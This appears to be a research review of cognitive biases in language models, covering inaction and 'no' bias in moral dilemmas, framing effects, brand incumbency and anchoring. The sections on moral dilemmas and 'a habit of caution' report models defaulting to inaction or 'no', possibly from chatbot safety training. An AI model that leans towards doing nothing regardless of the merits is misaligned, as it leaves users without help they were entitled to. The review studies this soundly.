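Trading simulations provide weaker evidence. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) compared 16 strongly loss-averse trading agents with 16 weakly loss-averse ones. Loss aversion means weighing losses more heavily than equal gains, which should make a trader reluctant to change style after losing money. All four models behaved broadly as the theory predicts, with DeepSeek showing the weakest effect. Because the experiment built the difference in loss aversion into the agents, it is better evidence of how well models play a character than of what they do unprompted.

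### Inaction in moral dilemmas

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) is the main comparison of how models and people treat inaction. Its first study gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative US sample and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all now old models. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

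In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than people. The effect is clearest in questions about helping others, such as whether to stay in a job you hate that benefits many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

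With the two versions weighted equally, the models chose inaction about 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. They also chose the altruistic option about 75% of the time, so a benefit to others could offset their tendency towards inaction.

The second study, with 474 people, tested whether rewording a question changed the answer. Asking "do you stay?" instead of "do you leave?" reverses the meaning of "yes" without changing the options. Most of the models leaned towards "no" under both wordings, while people did not. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, named GPT-4o as the exception. The preference for inaction also reappeared.

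A third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and found both biases again. 404 Media reports that the gap between the two wordings in these dilemmas was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

### Inaction or the word "no"?

The tendency to answer "no" complicates any test in which "no" always means doing nothing. The 218 pairs of dilemmas in *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) have this problem. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for an instruction, and the question is whether to tell them to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to act, and the question is whether to stop them.

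A model that wants to end the deer's suffering should answer "yes" and then "no", and one that opposes killing it should answer "no" and then "yes". Answering "no" to both means leaving events alone, whatever happens to the deer. These are some of the results:

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
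| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

A model answering at random would say "no" to both questions 25% of the time and "yes" to both equally often, so the gap between those two columns is more informative than either alone. Gemma leans heavily towards inaction, while Gemini leans towards action. GPT-4o shows no clear lean, even though it was one of the models in Cheung's study.

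The percentages probably overstate what would happen with ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when told to reason from different ethical theories. The eight models in the main test answered "no" to both an average of 30% of the time on these dilemmas, but 17% of the time on a random sample from the full pool. The study had no human group, so the results cannot show whether the models do this more often than people.

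Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, examined the "no" tendency directly, using 20 dilemmas, ten recent models and about 1.35 million trials. The story and the two possible courses of action stayed fixed, and the model had to say either whether it approved of a course or whether it opposed it. The bias can be written as:

Bias = P(yes | "do you approve?") + P(yes | "do you oppose?") − 1

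A consistent model scores 0, and one that always answers "no" scores −1. With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" before "no". Huang attributes −0.70 to a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 to a bias towards the option listed last. Listing "no" first reverses the position effect, which implies a score of about −0.49.

The same formula applies to the deer-style dilemmas, where it equals the rate of "yes" to both minus the rate of "no" to both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores only −0.17. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different stories and prompts, but the pull towards "no" evidently depends a lot on the question. The −0.17 could come from a preference for the word "no", a preference for inaction, or both. Adding questions in which "yes" means doing nothing, such as "will you let your friend go ahead?", would separate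 the two preferences.

Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels does not remove every problem. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". In Huang's experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna with no reasoning looked almost unbiased on the yes-no questions, with a score of −0.08. When the answers had labels such as A and B, it favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42. It tended to approve when asked whether it approved, and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. The older models had the opposite tendency, towards "no".

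### A habit of caution?

Developers train chatbots to avoid causing harm, which might make them less likely to recommend drastic steps. Cheung and colleagues tested this in a fourth study by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version showed strong biases towards inaction and "no", but the base model and Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments, did not. So further training does not by itself create the biases, but training for chatbot use may. The evidence comes from a single model family.

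A general reluctance to commit is a less likely explanation. When Huang let models answer the dilemmas in their own words, 97.5% of the responses clearly chose one of the two options. But Lee and colleagues forbade refusals and hedging, so a model that would otherwise have declined to answer may have said "no" instead.

Asking models for a tentative answer first can also make them favour inaction more. When Lee and colleagues asked the eight models to reason before answering, the average rate of "no" to both fell from 30% to 14%, although "yes" to both rose from 6% to 14%. When they instead asked for a tentative answer and then asked the model to imagine the default reversed, the rate of "no" to both rose to 57%. They suggest the later reasoning may rationalise the model's initial "no".

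### When staying put makes sense

Outside a questionnaire, changing supplier or software takes time and can go wrong, so staying can be the right choice. Suppose that switching coffee supplier costs £200 and the new contract lasts a year. If the new supplier saves the company £10 a month, the total saving is £120, which is less than the switching cost, and the company should stay. It should switch if the saving is £30 a month, or £360 in total. Swapping which supplier is the current one does not control for this, because the switching cost favours staying in both versions. The experimenter has to state the cost and then find the saving at which the agent switches. An agent that switches only when the saving reaches £50 a month needs a total saving of £600 to accept a £200 cost.

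Samuelson and Zeckhauser ran a test of this kind on students, who imagined running a firm that could move between an older and a newer office, with the new landlord paying the moving costs. Those who started in the newer office wanted an average rent cut of 22.4% to move to the older one, while those who started in the older office would accept a rent increase equivalent to only 10.1% on the same scale to move to the newer one. Without a bias toward the status quo, the two figures should have been nearly equal.

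The closest measurement for models tests whether they favour familiar brands, rather than a user's current supplier. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) compared well-known brands with invented ones in product recommendations. When specifications were identical, models recommended the invented brand only 3.6% to 6.0% of the time. When it had the smallest advantage tested in rating, price, reviews or ingredients, they recommended it 64% to 80% of the time. A price cut of 7.3% or an extra 0.075 stars was estimated to offset the well-known brand's advantage. Claude switched much less readily than the GPT and Gemini models, choosing the invented brand 22% of the time when it had the smallest rating advantage, compared with 92% for GPT and 83% for Gemini.

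GPT and Gemini mostly used familiarity to break ties. A shopper could defend doing the same, because a known brand has a track record and an invented one has none. A company's current supplier also has a track record, so to measure bias towards that supplier, an experimenter would have to give the agent equally good records for the current supplier and the alternative.

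## Does gain or loss wording change what models choose?

Gain or loss wording strongly affects models that answer directly, and some change their choices more than people do. Reasoning models choose more consistently between gambles with stated payoffs, but their advice still changes when a user gives the odds of failure instead of the odds of success.

### The 600-lives problem, step by step

The two versions of the disease problem, in which 600 lives are at stake, describe the same pair of programmes:

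| | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | 200 saved | 1/3 chance of 600 saved, 2/3 chance of none saved |
| Loss wording | 400 dead | 1/3 chance of none dead, 2/3 chance of 600 dead |
| Expected survivors | 200 | (1/3 × 600) + (2/3 × 0) = 200 |
| Expected deaths | 400 | (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 600) = 400 |

Tversky and Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, noted that the two programmes have equal expected value, so a chooser could reasonably take either one. Switching programmes only because the wording changed is much harder to defend. The 50-point gap between the two groups in their experiment implies that at least half of people would have switched under the other wording.

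Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 prospect theory offers an explanation. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost counts for less than the one before. Suppose, for example, that an outcome counts as the square root of the number of lives saved or lost. Under gain wording, the certain programme counts as a gain of √200 ≈ 14.1 and the gamble as a gain of 1/3 × √600 ≈ 8.2, so the certain programme looks better. Under loss wording, the certain programme counts as a loss of √400 = 20 and the gamble as a loss of 2/3 × √600 ≈ 16.3, so the gamble looks better.

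Psychologists call this risky-choice framing. In 1998, Irwin Levin, Sandra Schneider and Gary Gaeth distinguished it from two other kinds of framing. Attribute framing describes one feature positively or negatively, for example by calling a coffee machine "95% trouble-free" or "5% faulty". It involves no gamble, and the negative description makes the machine look worse. Goal framing stresses either the benefit of acting or the loss from not acting, as in the warning that buyers without a protection plan "could lose the full £149".

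The distinction matters because loss wording makes people more willing to gamble in the 600-lives problem, but a negative description of a risky product should make them less willing to buy it.

### Six models that answered directly

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested risky-choice framing on six models, all much less capable than today's strongest, and collected 11,519 choices. Each of the four scenarios put 600 units at risk: people in an outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, pieces of municipal equipment in a storm, or hectares of forest in a wildfire. The certain option saved a third of the units, and the gamble saved either all or none of them.

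In the outbreak and storm scenarios, the gamble had a one-in-three chance of success, so the two options had the same expected outcome. In the other two, the chance was somewhere between 10% and 50%, so which option was better on average depended on the chance the model assumed. Every scenario had a mirrored version with the same facts in the opposite wording. Without the mirrored versions, a general tendency to gamble more with forests than with money could have been mistaken for a framing effect.

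The wording gap is the percentage of certain choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording. In some runs, the models could also open information cards before choosing. These are the results, with gaps in percentage points calculated before rounding:

| Model | Certain option with no cards, gain / loss | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
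| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

With no cards, all six models shifted in the same direction as people, by 27 to 79 points. Four shifted by more than the 50-point gap in the 1981 experiment, although later replications with people found an effect about half that size. The comparison is also loose because only one of the four scenarios resembles the 1981 problem.

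The gap also changed when Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the scenarios but kept the numbers and the gain or loss wording the same. With no cards, it varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A test that uses one wording of one vignette could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how susceptible a model is to framing.

### More to read before choosing

Each of the seven cards had a line about both options under a heading such as cost, timing, reliability or worst case. If wording matters because a short vignette gives a model little other information, extra detail should weaken the effect of wording.

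In every model, the gap was smaller with two cards than with none, but it rarely became negligible. Chandramouli and Gernand set a threshold of 10 points before running most of the experiment and required the whole confidence interval to fall within it. Of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two passed. Qwen3's gap grew back to 10 points at four cards, and GPT-4o-mini ended with a larger gap than it had with no cards.

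Part of the initial drop may come from the prompt format. With no cards, the model answered straight away, but with cards it first named the ones it wanted and answered in a second turn. The format was the same for two, three and four cards, so comparisons between those limits avoid this difference. From two cards to four, the gap shrank by 7 to 13 points in four models, but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and 30 in GPT-4o-mini.

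The cards also favour the certain option. In the outbreak scenario, for example, they add that the gamble takes about two weeks to work and has unknown side effects. With cards, the models chose the certain option at least 96% of the time under gain wording, so a push towards it could show up only under loss wording. This would narrow the gap even if the models were still just as sensitive to wording. Testing a second set of cards that favoured the gamble would help to show whether the cards reduce that sensitivity or just push models towards the certain option.

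Under loss wording, GPT-4o-mini chose the certain option 60% of the time with two cards but only 34% with four, even though it had more reasons to choose it with four. A push towards the certain option cannot explain this drop.

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios to 198 students at Penn State, who could open up to four cards each time. When the students opened one card or none, they chose the certain option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. There was no clear gap when they opened more cards.

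These figures are weak evidence about people. The students did not see the mirrored versions, and they always answered the two gain scenarios before the two loss scenarios. Topic or fatigue could explain some of the gap, and the students did open fewer cards later in the survey. The students also chose how many cards to open, so those who read more may have differed in other ways from those who read less. The data cannot show that information reduces framing effects in people, or that the models are more susceptible than the students.

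### Reasoning models and people

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, made a more direct comparison by giving 20 models and 360 people in the US the same choices between pairs of gambles. One choice was between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain gain of 3,500. Its loss version replaced these gains with losses of the same size.

The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much as someone maximising expected payoff would, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. For conversational models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. People's choices had almost no relation to expected payoff (0.14). Neither group of models closely resembled people, and the highest correlation between a leading model and people was 0.42, for Claude Haiku.

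Conversational models were also sensitive to the order of the options and to whether the amounts were gains or losses. Reasoning models were largely insensitive to both, and people were closer to the reasoning models than to the conversational ones. Ge and colleagues measured the gain-loss part with this formula:

Frame consistency = 1 − average of |P(gain) − (1 − P(loss))|

P(gain) is the share choosing an option when the amounts are winnings, and P(loss) is the share choosing the corresponding option when they are losses. A score of 1 means perfectly consistent choices.

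This is a different test from the 600-lives problem. Winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different outcomes, not two descriptions of the same outcome. The gamble is better on average in the gain version (4,000 against 3,500) and worse in the loss version, so someone maximising expected payoff should switch, and the formula treats switching as consistent. Here is how it would score four imaginary choosers:

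| Chooser | P(gamble), gains | P(gamble), losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected payoff | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes the certain gain but gambles on losses | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always takes the certain option | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The second chooser follows the pattern that prospect theory predicts for people, and still gets a perfect score. The fourth suggests why people may have looked less sensitive than conversational models. Ge and colleagues pooled all the human answers, and in the behavioural model they fitted to choices with stated odds, people choose almost at random between losses. A group that splits evenly in the loss version cannot score below 0.5, however it chooses in the gain version. Most language models were more decisive, so they could score lower. The difference between people and conversational models may therefore not hold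 when the same outcomes are worded differently.

To find out what separates the two groups, Ge and colleagues compared related versions of open models. In the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, the versions trained for mathematical reasoning came closer to maximising expected payoff than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions. The researchers conclude that mathematical training is probably a key difference.

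Comparing the paired models cannot fully separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of working through a problem before answering. Olmo 3 also complicates the explanation. Its developers built the 7-billion-parameter conversational model from an early version of the reasoning model, so it had already received some of the reasoning training, yet it still behaved like a conversational model.

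Ge and colleagues' results are compatible with Chandramouli and Gernand's. All six of Chandramouli and Gernand's models answered directly, with Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning stage switched off, so one would expect large framing effects, given the results for conversational models. But neither study shows how reasoning models respond to the 600-lives problem in both wordings, because Chandramouli and Gernand did not test reasoning models, and Ge and colleagues changed the outcomes along with the wording.

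### The same odds, different advice

Reasoning models do respond to wording in a different task. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions in healthcare, finance, education and careers, and law. In one, a user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The prompt gives either a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome or a 40% chance that it will not. The model must answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

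Switching from gain to loss wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases. Of these changes, 98% were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.63% of all cases switched between "yes" and "no". The most common change was from "uncertain" to "no", followed by "yes" to "uncertain". Together, these two made up 92% of all changes, so loss wording mostly made the advice more cautious.

This is the opposite of the effect in the 600-lives problem, where loss wording makes the gamble more attractive. Zhang and colleagues call their test gain-loss framing, but it is closer to attribute framing because each prompt describes a single risky action by its chance of success or failure. So an agent could be more willing to take risks under one kind of loss wording and less willing under another.

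GPT-5 changed its answer in 33.4% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 32.6%. Both are reasoning models, yet they changed more often than GPT-4.1-mini (29.2%). Rates ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Reasoning gave no clear protection, probably because these prompts leave little to calculate. They give the chance of success but not how much would be gained from success or lost from failure, so a 60% chance could reasonably lead to "yes" or "uncertain". Ge's gambles include all the payoffs, so multiplication gives a definite answer.

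Random variation explains little of the effect. In a follow-up with three models and 32 scenarios, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the prompts in a more conversational style and ran each three times. Answers to the same prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to prompts with opposite wording.

### Stating both probabilities

The follow-up also tested a remedy called probability canonicalization, which replaces the one-sided statement with a sentence giving both probabilities. For the startup, the prompt would say that the chance of a positive outcome is 60% and the chance of no positive outcome is 40%. Canonicalization reduced the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%. Telling the model to work out both probabilities and ignore the wording reduced it only to 22.8%.

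The 6.7% disagreement rate does not show that the model has become less susceptible to framing, because the remedy replaces the gain and loss statements with the same sentence, which makes the two prompts identical. Running a single prompt twice would probably produce about as much disagreement. The new sentence also puts the positive outcome first, and reversing the order might change the advice.

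Still, a developer could use this approach in an agent if the software reliably finds and rewrites one-sided probabilities. It may be important to replace the original statement rather than add a second one. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, GPT-4o-mini usually opened both the benefits card and the worst-case card when it could open four cards, so it saw the outcomes described as both gains and losses. But the options kept their original wording, and the gap was still 66 points.

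Advice can be consistent and still be bad. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the models' answers were right, and most of their scenarios do not contain enough information to tell.

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports an even larger shift, but its design does not isolate gain or loss wording. Wang and Zhang asked 82 models to vote for A or B. In one prompt, anyone choosing A would survive, while anyone choosing B would die if fewer than half chose B. In the other, those who chose B would die if a majority chose A, while everyone would survive if a majority chose B. The share of B answers rose from 4.3% with the first prompt to 68.8% with the second.

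Both prompts mention death and survival, but only the first states that A is safe, and only the second states that everyone survives if most people choose B. The prompts may also create different expectations about how others will vote, which affects the best choice. The experiment shows that models respond strongly to which facts a prompt states, rather than to whether it describes the same fact as a gain or a loss.

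### Could models be repeating the textbook?

The 600-lives problem appears in many textbooks and articles, usually with the human results, so most models have probably seen it in training. Models have certainly learned other psychological tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four common questionnaires and found that models could reproduce the questions, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

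A model that has read about a framing experiment could show a framing effect because it repeats the human pattern. It could also recognise the problem as a famous trick question and answer both versions alike, which would hide a framing effect.

Chandramouli and Gernand found a possible sign of the first problem. Once GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had cards to read, they chose the certain option in at least 96.7% of runs in every scenario except the outbreak with loss wording, where the rates were 73% and 66%. The outbreak scenario is the closest to the textbook version, but it is also the only one that mentions deaths, which might itself affect the choice. The gain wording also leaves out what happens to the other 400 people when 200 are saved, so a model might not treat the two versions as equivalent.

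Memory of the outbreak problem cannot explain the whole effect when there were no cards, because the gap also appeared when only the storm and wildfire scenarios used loss wording. But those scenarios reuse the numbers 600, 400 and 200, so a model could still recognise the template.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested familiarity more directly with gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model saw either the textbook problem or an invented equivalent, and the prompt either named the psychological effect under study or presented the problem as a routine task. The figures show the gap in certain choices between gain and loss wording:

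| | Routine task | Effect named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook problem | 2 points | 62 points |
| Invented problem | 2 points | 79 points |

The model showed the human pattern only when the prompt named the effect. Otherwise, it almost always chose the certain option under both wordings, even on the textbook problem. The larger gap on the invented problem suggests that the model was not simply repeating the published percentages. It may have learned the general rule that people in framing experiments gamble more under loss wording, and applied it when given the effect's name. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the difference between 62 and 79 points could be due to the particular stories.

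The near-zero result for the routine task is some evidence that a reasoning model can resist true rewording. But a model that nearly always chooses the certain option may still shift in ways its choices do not show. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) could measure such shifts in Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

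Jev chose the certain option in all 500 runs of the original framing problem under gain wording and in 97% of runs under loss wording. Wording therefore had little effect on its choices, but loss wording raised the average probability it gave to the gamble by 34 points. In an edited version of the problem, Jev always chose the certain option, and loss wording lowered the probability of the gamble by 11 points. The human shift toward the gamble appeared only in the familiar version, as one would expect if Jev had learned it from the textbook problem. But only one edited scenario was tested, so the change of story could also explain the difference.

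Small shifts in a model's probabilities can change what software does. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer service system that handles a request automatically when the model gives that option a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise passes it to a person. A fall from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person, even though the model's preferred option stayed the same.

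A better test of memorisation would use many new stories with unfamiliar numbers. Suppose a frost threatens 840 seedlings. One treatment saves 210 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving them all. In the loss version, 630 die for certain with the first treatment, and there is a three-in-four chance that all 840 die with the second. Both treatments save 210 seedlings on average. If a model shows the human pattern in the 600-lives problem but not in problems like this, memorisation is the likely cause. If it shows the pattern in both, it could still be following a general rule learned from descriptions of framing experiments. Kenneth Payne has tried removing the language from the test instead.

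## How far do irrelevant numbers pull model estimates?

A random number can strongly shift the estimates of small language models, but it has little effect on the strongest models tested, which can often answer correctly without it. Numbers that might be informative, such as a forecast or a suggested price, have large effects even on capable models. Adjusting toward such a number is sometimes sensible, so the size of the shift alone doesn't show how biased a model is.

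### The anchoring index

The usual measure is the anchoring index, which is the gap between the median estimates after high and low anchors divided by the gap between the anchors. Suppose an agent estimates what the coffee machine is worth. Its median estimate is £170 when the page shows "was £249" and £150 when it shows "was £169". The index is (170 − 150) / (249 − 169) = 0.25, so each extra pound on the old price adds 25p to the estimate. A negative index would mean the estimates moved in the opposite direction to the anchors.

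The index misses any shift that both anchors cause. If each "was" price raises the estimate by £30 compared with a page that shows no old price, the index is 0. Detecting that shift requires a control condition without an anchor.

### When is it sensible to follow a number?

An old price is evidence of what a machine is worth, while a number from a slot machine is not. Suppose that an agent's own guess and the number it sees are both right on average, with independent errors. The best estimate then weights them by their precision:

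Best estimate = w × number shown + (1 − w) × own guess

w = variance of own guess / (variance of own guess + variance of number shown)

Raising the number by £1 raises the best estimate by w pounds, so w is also the anchoring index of an ideal estimator. If the agent's guess is typically off by £40 and the old price by £20, w is 1,600 / (1,600 + 400) = 0.8. w is 0 if the number is random, and close to 0 if the agent already knows the answer, however reliable the number is.

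Bose found that gpt-oss-120B's median index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and 0.90 to 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, where the model more or less repeated the anchor. Telling the model that the test was about anchoring slightly increased the effect. But the model had no other information about the invented quantities, so using the anchor may have been reasonable. People tend to fall between these extremes, because they partly follow an anchor even when they know something about the answer.

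The benchmark *AnchorBench* (Borjigin et al., 2026) separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) did this by giving models the same numbers and attributing them either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable reference source. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true answer, and the low anchor was the true answer divided by 1.5.

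Jhang calculated the index from logarithms, so overestimating by half counts the same as underestimating by a third. When the label was "random", the average index was 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a small model running without a reasoning stage, which means it treated the number almost as if it were the answer. The average was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120B and also small for two much newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The low scores are harder to interpret, because GPT-6.1 Sol had already answered many of the questions correctly in a preliminary round.

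Legal judgments have no single right answer that a model can recall. In a 2006 experiment by Englich and colleagues, the sentences that experienced legal professionals gave varied with the total of two dice they had thrown themselves. Imperatrice and colleagues adapted this for Jev, the model that returns a probability for each option, by putting a dice total before a shoplifting case. Changing the total changed the average sentence implied by the probabilities. Doing well on trick questions did not protect Jev from this effect, since it answered nine of them, including ones about arithmetic, correctly in all 500 runs of each.

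### Fjords and slot machines

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison of models. Its dataset, SynAnchors, includes 60 questions that require a comparison with a given number before an estimate. An example is whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. Another 40 questions follow an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican.

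The two kinds of question differ in how relevant the number seems. A number from a slot machine has no apparent connection to pelicans, but someone who mentions 2,500 in a question about fjords may have chosen that number because it is plausible.

For most models, the researchers collected 100 answers per condition. They counted a "higher or lower" question as anchored if the difference between the two groups was statistically significant and the index exceeded 0.4. For the slot-machine questions, they required a significant difference from the answers without a number, and an average change of more than 20%. These are the results for eight of the eleven models:

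| Model | Average index, "higher or lower" | Questions anchored, "higher or lower" | Questions anchored, slot machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

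Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the models anchor at least as much as people, whose anchoring index is usually 0.4 to 0.6. Only six of the eleven models scored above 0.4, and GPT-4o and both reasoning models scored lower. The human range also comes from other studies, which used different questions. Huang and colleagues chose questions whose answers the models did not know, which makes anchoring more likely than with familiar questions.

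Some scoring choices may also exaggerate the effect. The researchers took the absolute value of each question's index, so a shift away from the anchors counts as much as a shift towards them. The slot-machine score also ignores direction, and it rises when answers vary at random. If a model's estimates of a pelican's weight vary between 5 and 10 kilograms, its average change will be large even if the slot machine has no effect. The significance test removes some of these cases, but a small real shift combined with a lot of noise can still pass. This probably inflates the scores of the smallest models, whose answers tend to vary most.

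### Confidence protects even wrong answers

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, asked whether models are less affected by irrelevant numbers when they know the answer or just when they are confident in it. They tested six Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The set included a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a "distilled" model, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, from each family.

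The 50 questions came from earlier experiments on people. One asked how old Gandhi was when he died, sometimes after a statement that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or 79. Instead of collecting written answers, the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to each of nine candidate ages. Confidence was the highest of these probabilities when there was no anchor. The effect of the anchor was the total probability that moved from some candidates to others:

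Shift = ½ × Σ |P(candidate without anchor) − P(candidate with anchor)|

If the anchor lowers the probability of 78 from 60% to 50% and raises that of 79 from 10% to 20%, the shift is 0.1.

More confident answers shifted less toward the irrelevant number. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence was associated with a shift about 0.04 smaller, and accuracy made no detectable difference after accounting for confidence. The main results held in an expanded set of 99 questions. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), which traces anchoring through a model's internal circuits, describes anchoring as a lack of robustness rather than simply a lack of knowledge.

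Part of the link between a model's confidence and its resistance to anchors may be arithmetic. An anchor that doubles the odds of an answer raises its probability from 50% to 67% if the model was undecided between two answers, but might raise it only from 5% to 9.5% if the model was confident of a different answer. A confident model can therefore look more resistant even if the anchor affects its odds just as much, though its answer is still less likely to change.

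High anchors had more influence than low ones. In the instruction-tuned models, estimates moved towards the high anchor 78% to 86% of the time but towards the low anchor only 50% to 64% of the time, and the bottom of that range is close to chance. In the Gandhi question, both anchors were also among the nine candidate answers, so some of the shift could come from a general tendency to repeat recent numbers rather than from using the anchor as a starting point for an estimate.

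The finding means that an agent's resistance to an anchor is not evidence that its estimate is good. An agent that wrongly believes a coffee machine is certain to be worth £300 may ignore the "was" price and still overpay.

### Do stronger models anchor less?

Huang and colleagues found the least anchoring in reasoning models. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, simulated price negotiations between language models and told the seller to use anchoring against the buyer. Reasoning models were again less susceptible, and the personality traits assigned to the models made no significant difference.

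By contrast, Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, concluded that GPT-4 and GPT-4o are more consistently biased than the weaker GPT-3.5. They used 62 questions from a game in which people predict real events. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa the following Sunday. The prompt gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and the anchored versions added a forecast of 60°F from "Tom" or 76°F from "Sally". Other questions used facts as anchors, such as a share's lowest or highest price in the previous week.

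In 151 of 162 comparisons, the higher anchor produced higher answers. Nine of the eleven exceptions came from GPT-3.5, and this is the main evidence that stronger models are more consistently biased. But GPT-3.5's answers varied much more from run to run, and random variation can reverse the direction of a difference. A model whose answers vary less can therefore look more biased by this count, even if anchors shift its answers less on average.

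The pattern often reverses when the effect is measured by size. In one question where the two factual anchors were 28 units apart, the average answers differed by 22.5 units for GPT-3.5, 7.3 for GPT-4 and 3.8 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 also moved further towards the anchor than GPT-4o on most of the other questions with factual anchors. The results were different when the anchors were forecasts. In the Ottawa question, the two forecasts were 16 degrees apart, and the average answers differed by 13.8 degrees for GPT-3.5, 12.7 for GPT-4 and 15.3 for GPT-4o.

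This difference between facts and forecasts looks more like a judgment about which information to rely on than a general tendency to follow any number. Last week's extreme prices add little once the model has a typical recent price, but a forecast for Sunday could reflect information that the model lacks. The prompt did not include how accurate Tom and Sally usually are, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o relied on their forecasts too much.

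Lou and Sun's comparison with humans is unusually direct because people had answered the same questions in an earlier study. The average anchoring index was about 0.45 for GPT-4 and 0.61 for people. Eight of the questions replaced the useful fact with an irrelevant one, and the models showed no consistent anchoring on these. But these questions do not test irrelevant anchors. In one about votes for an online post, the irrelevant fact was the forum's subscriber count, but the anchors were relevant because they were the lowest and highest votes for recent posts.

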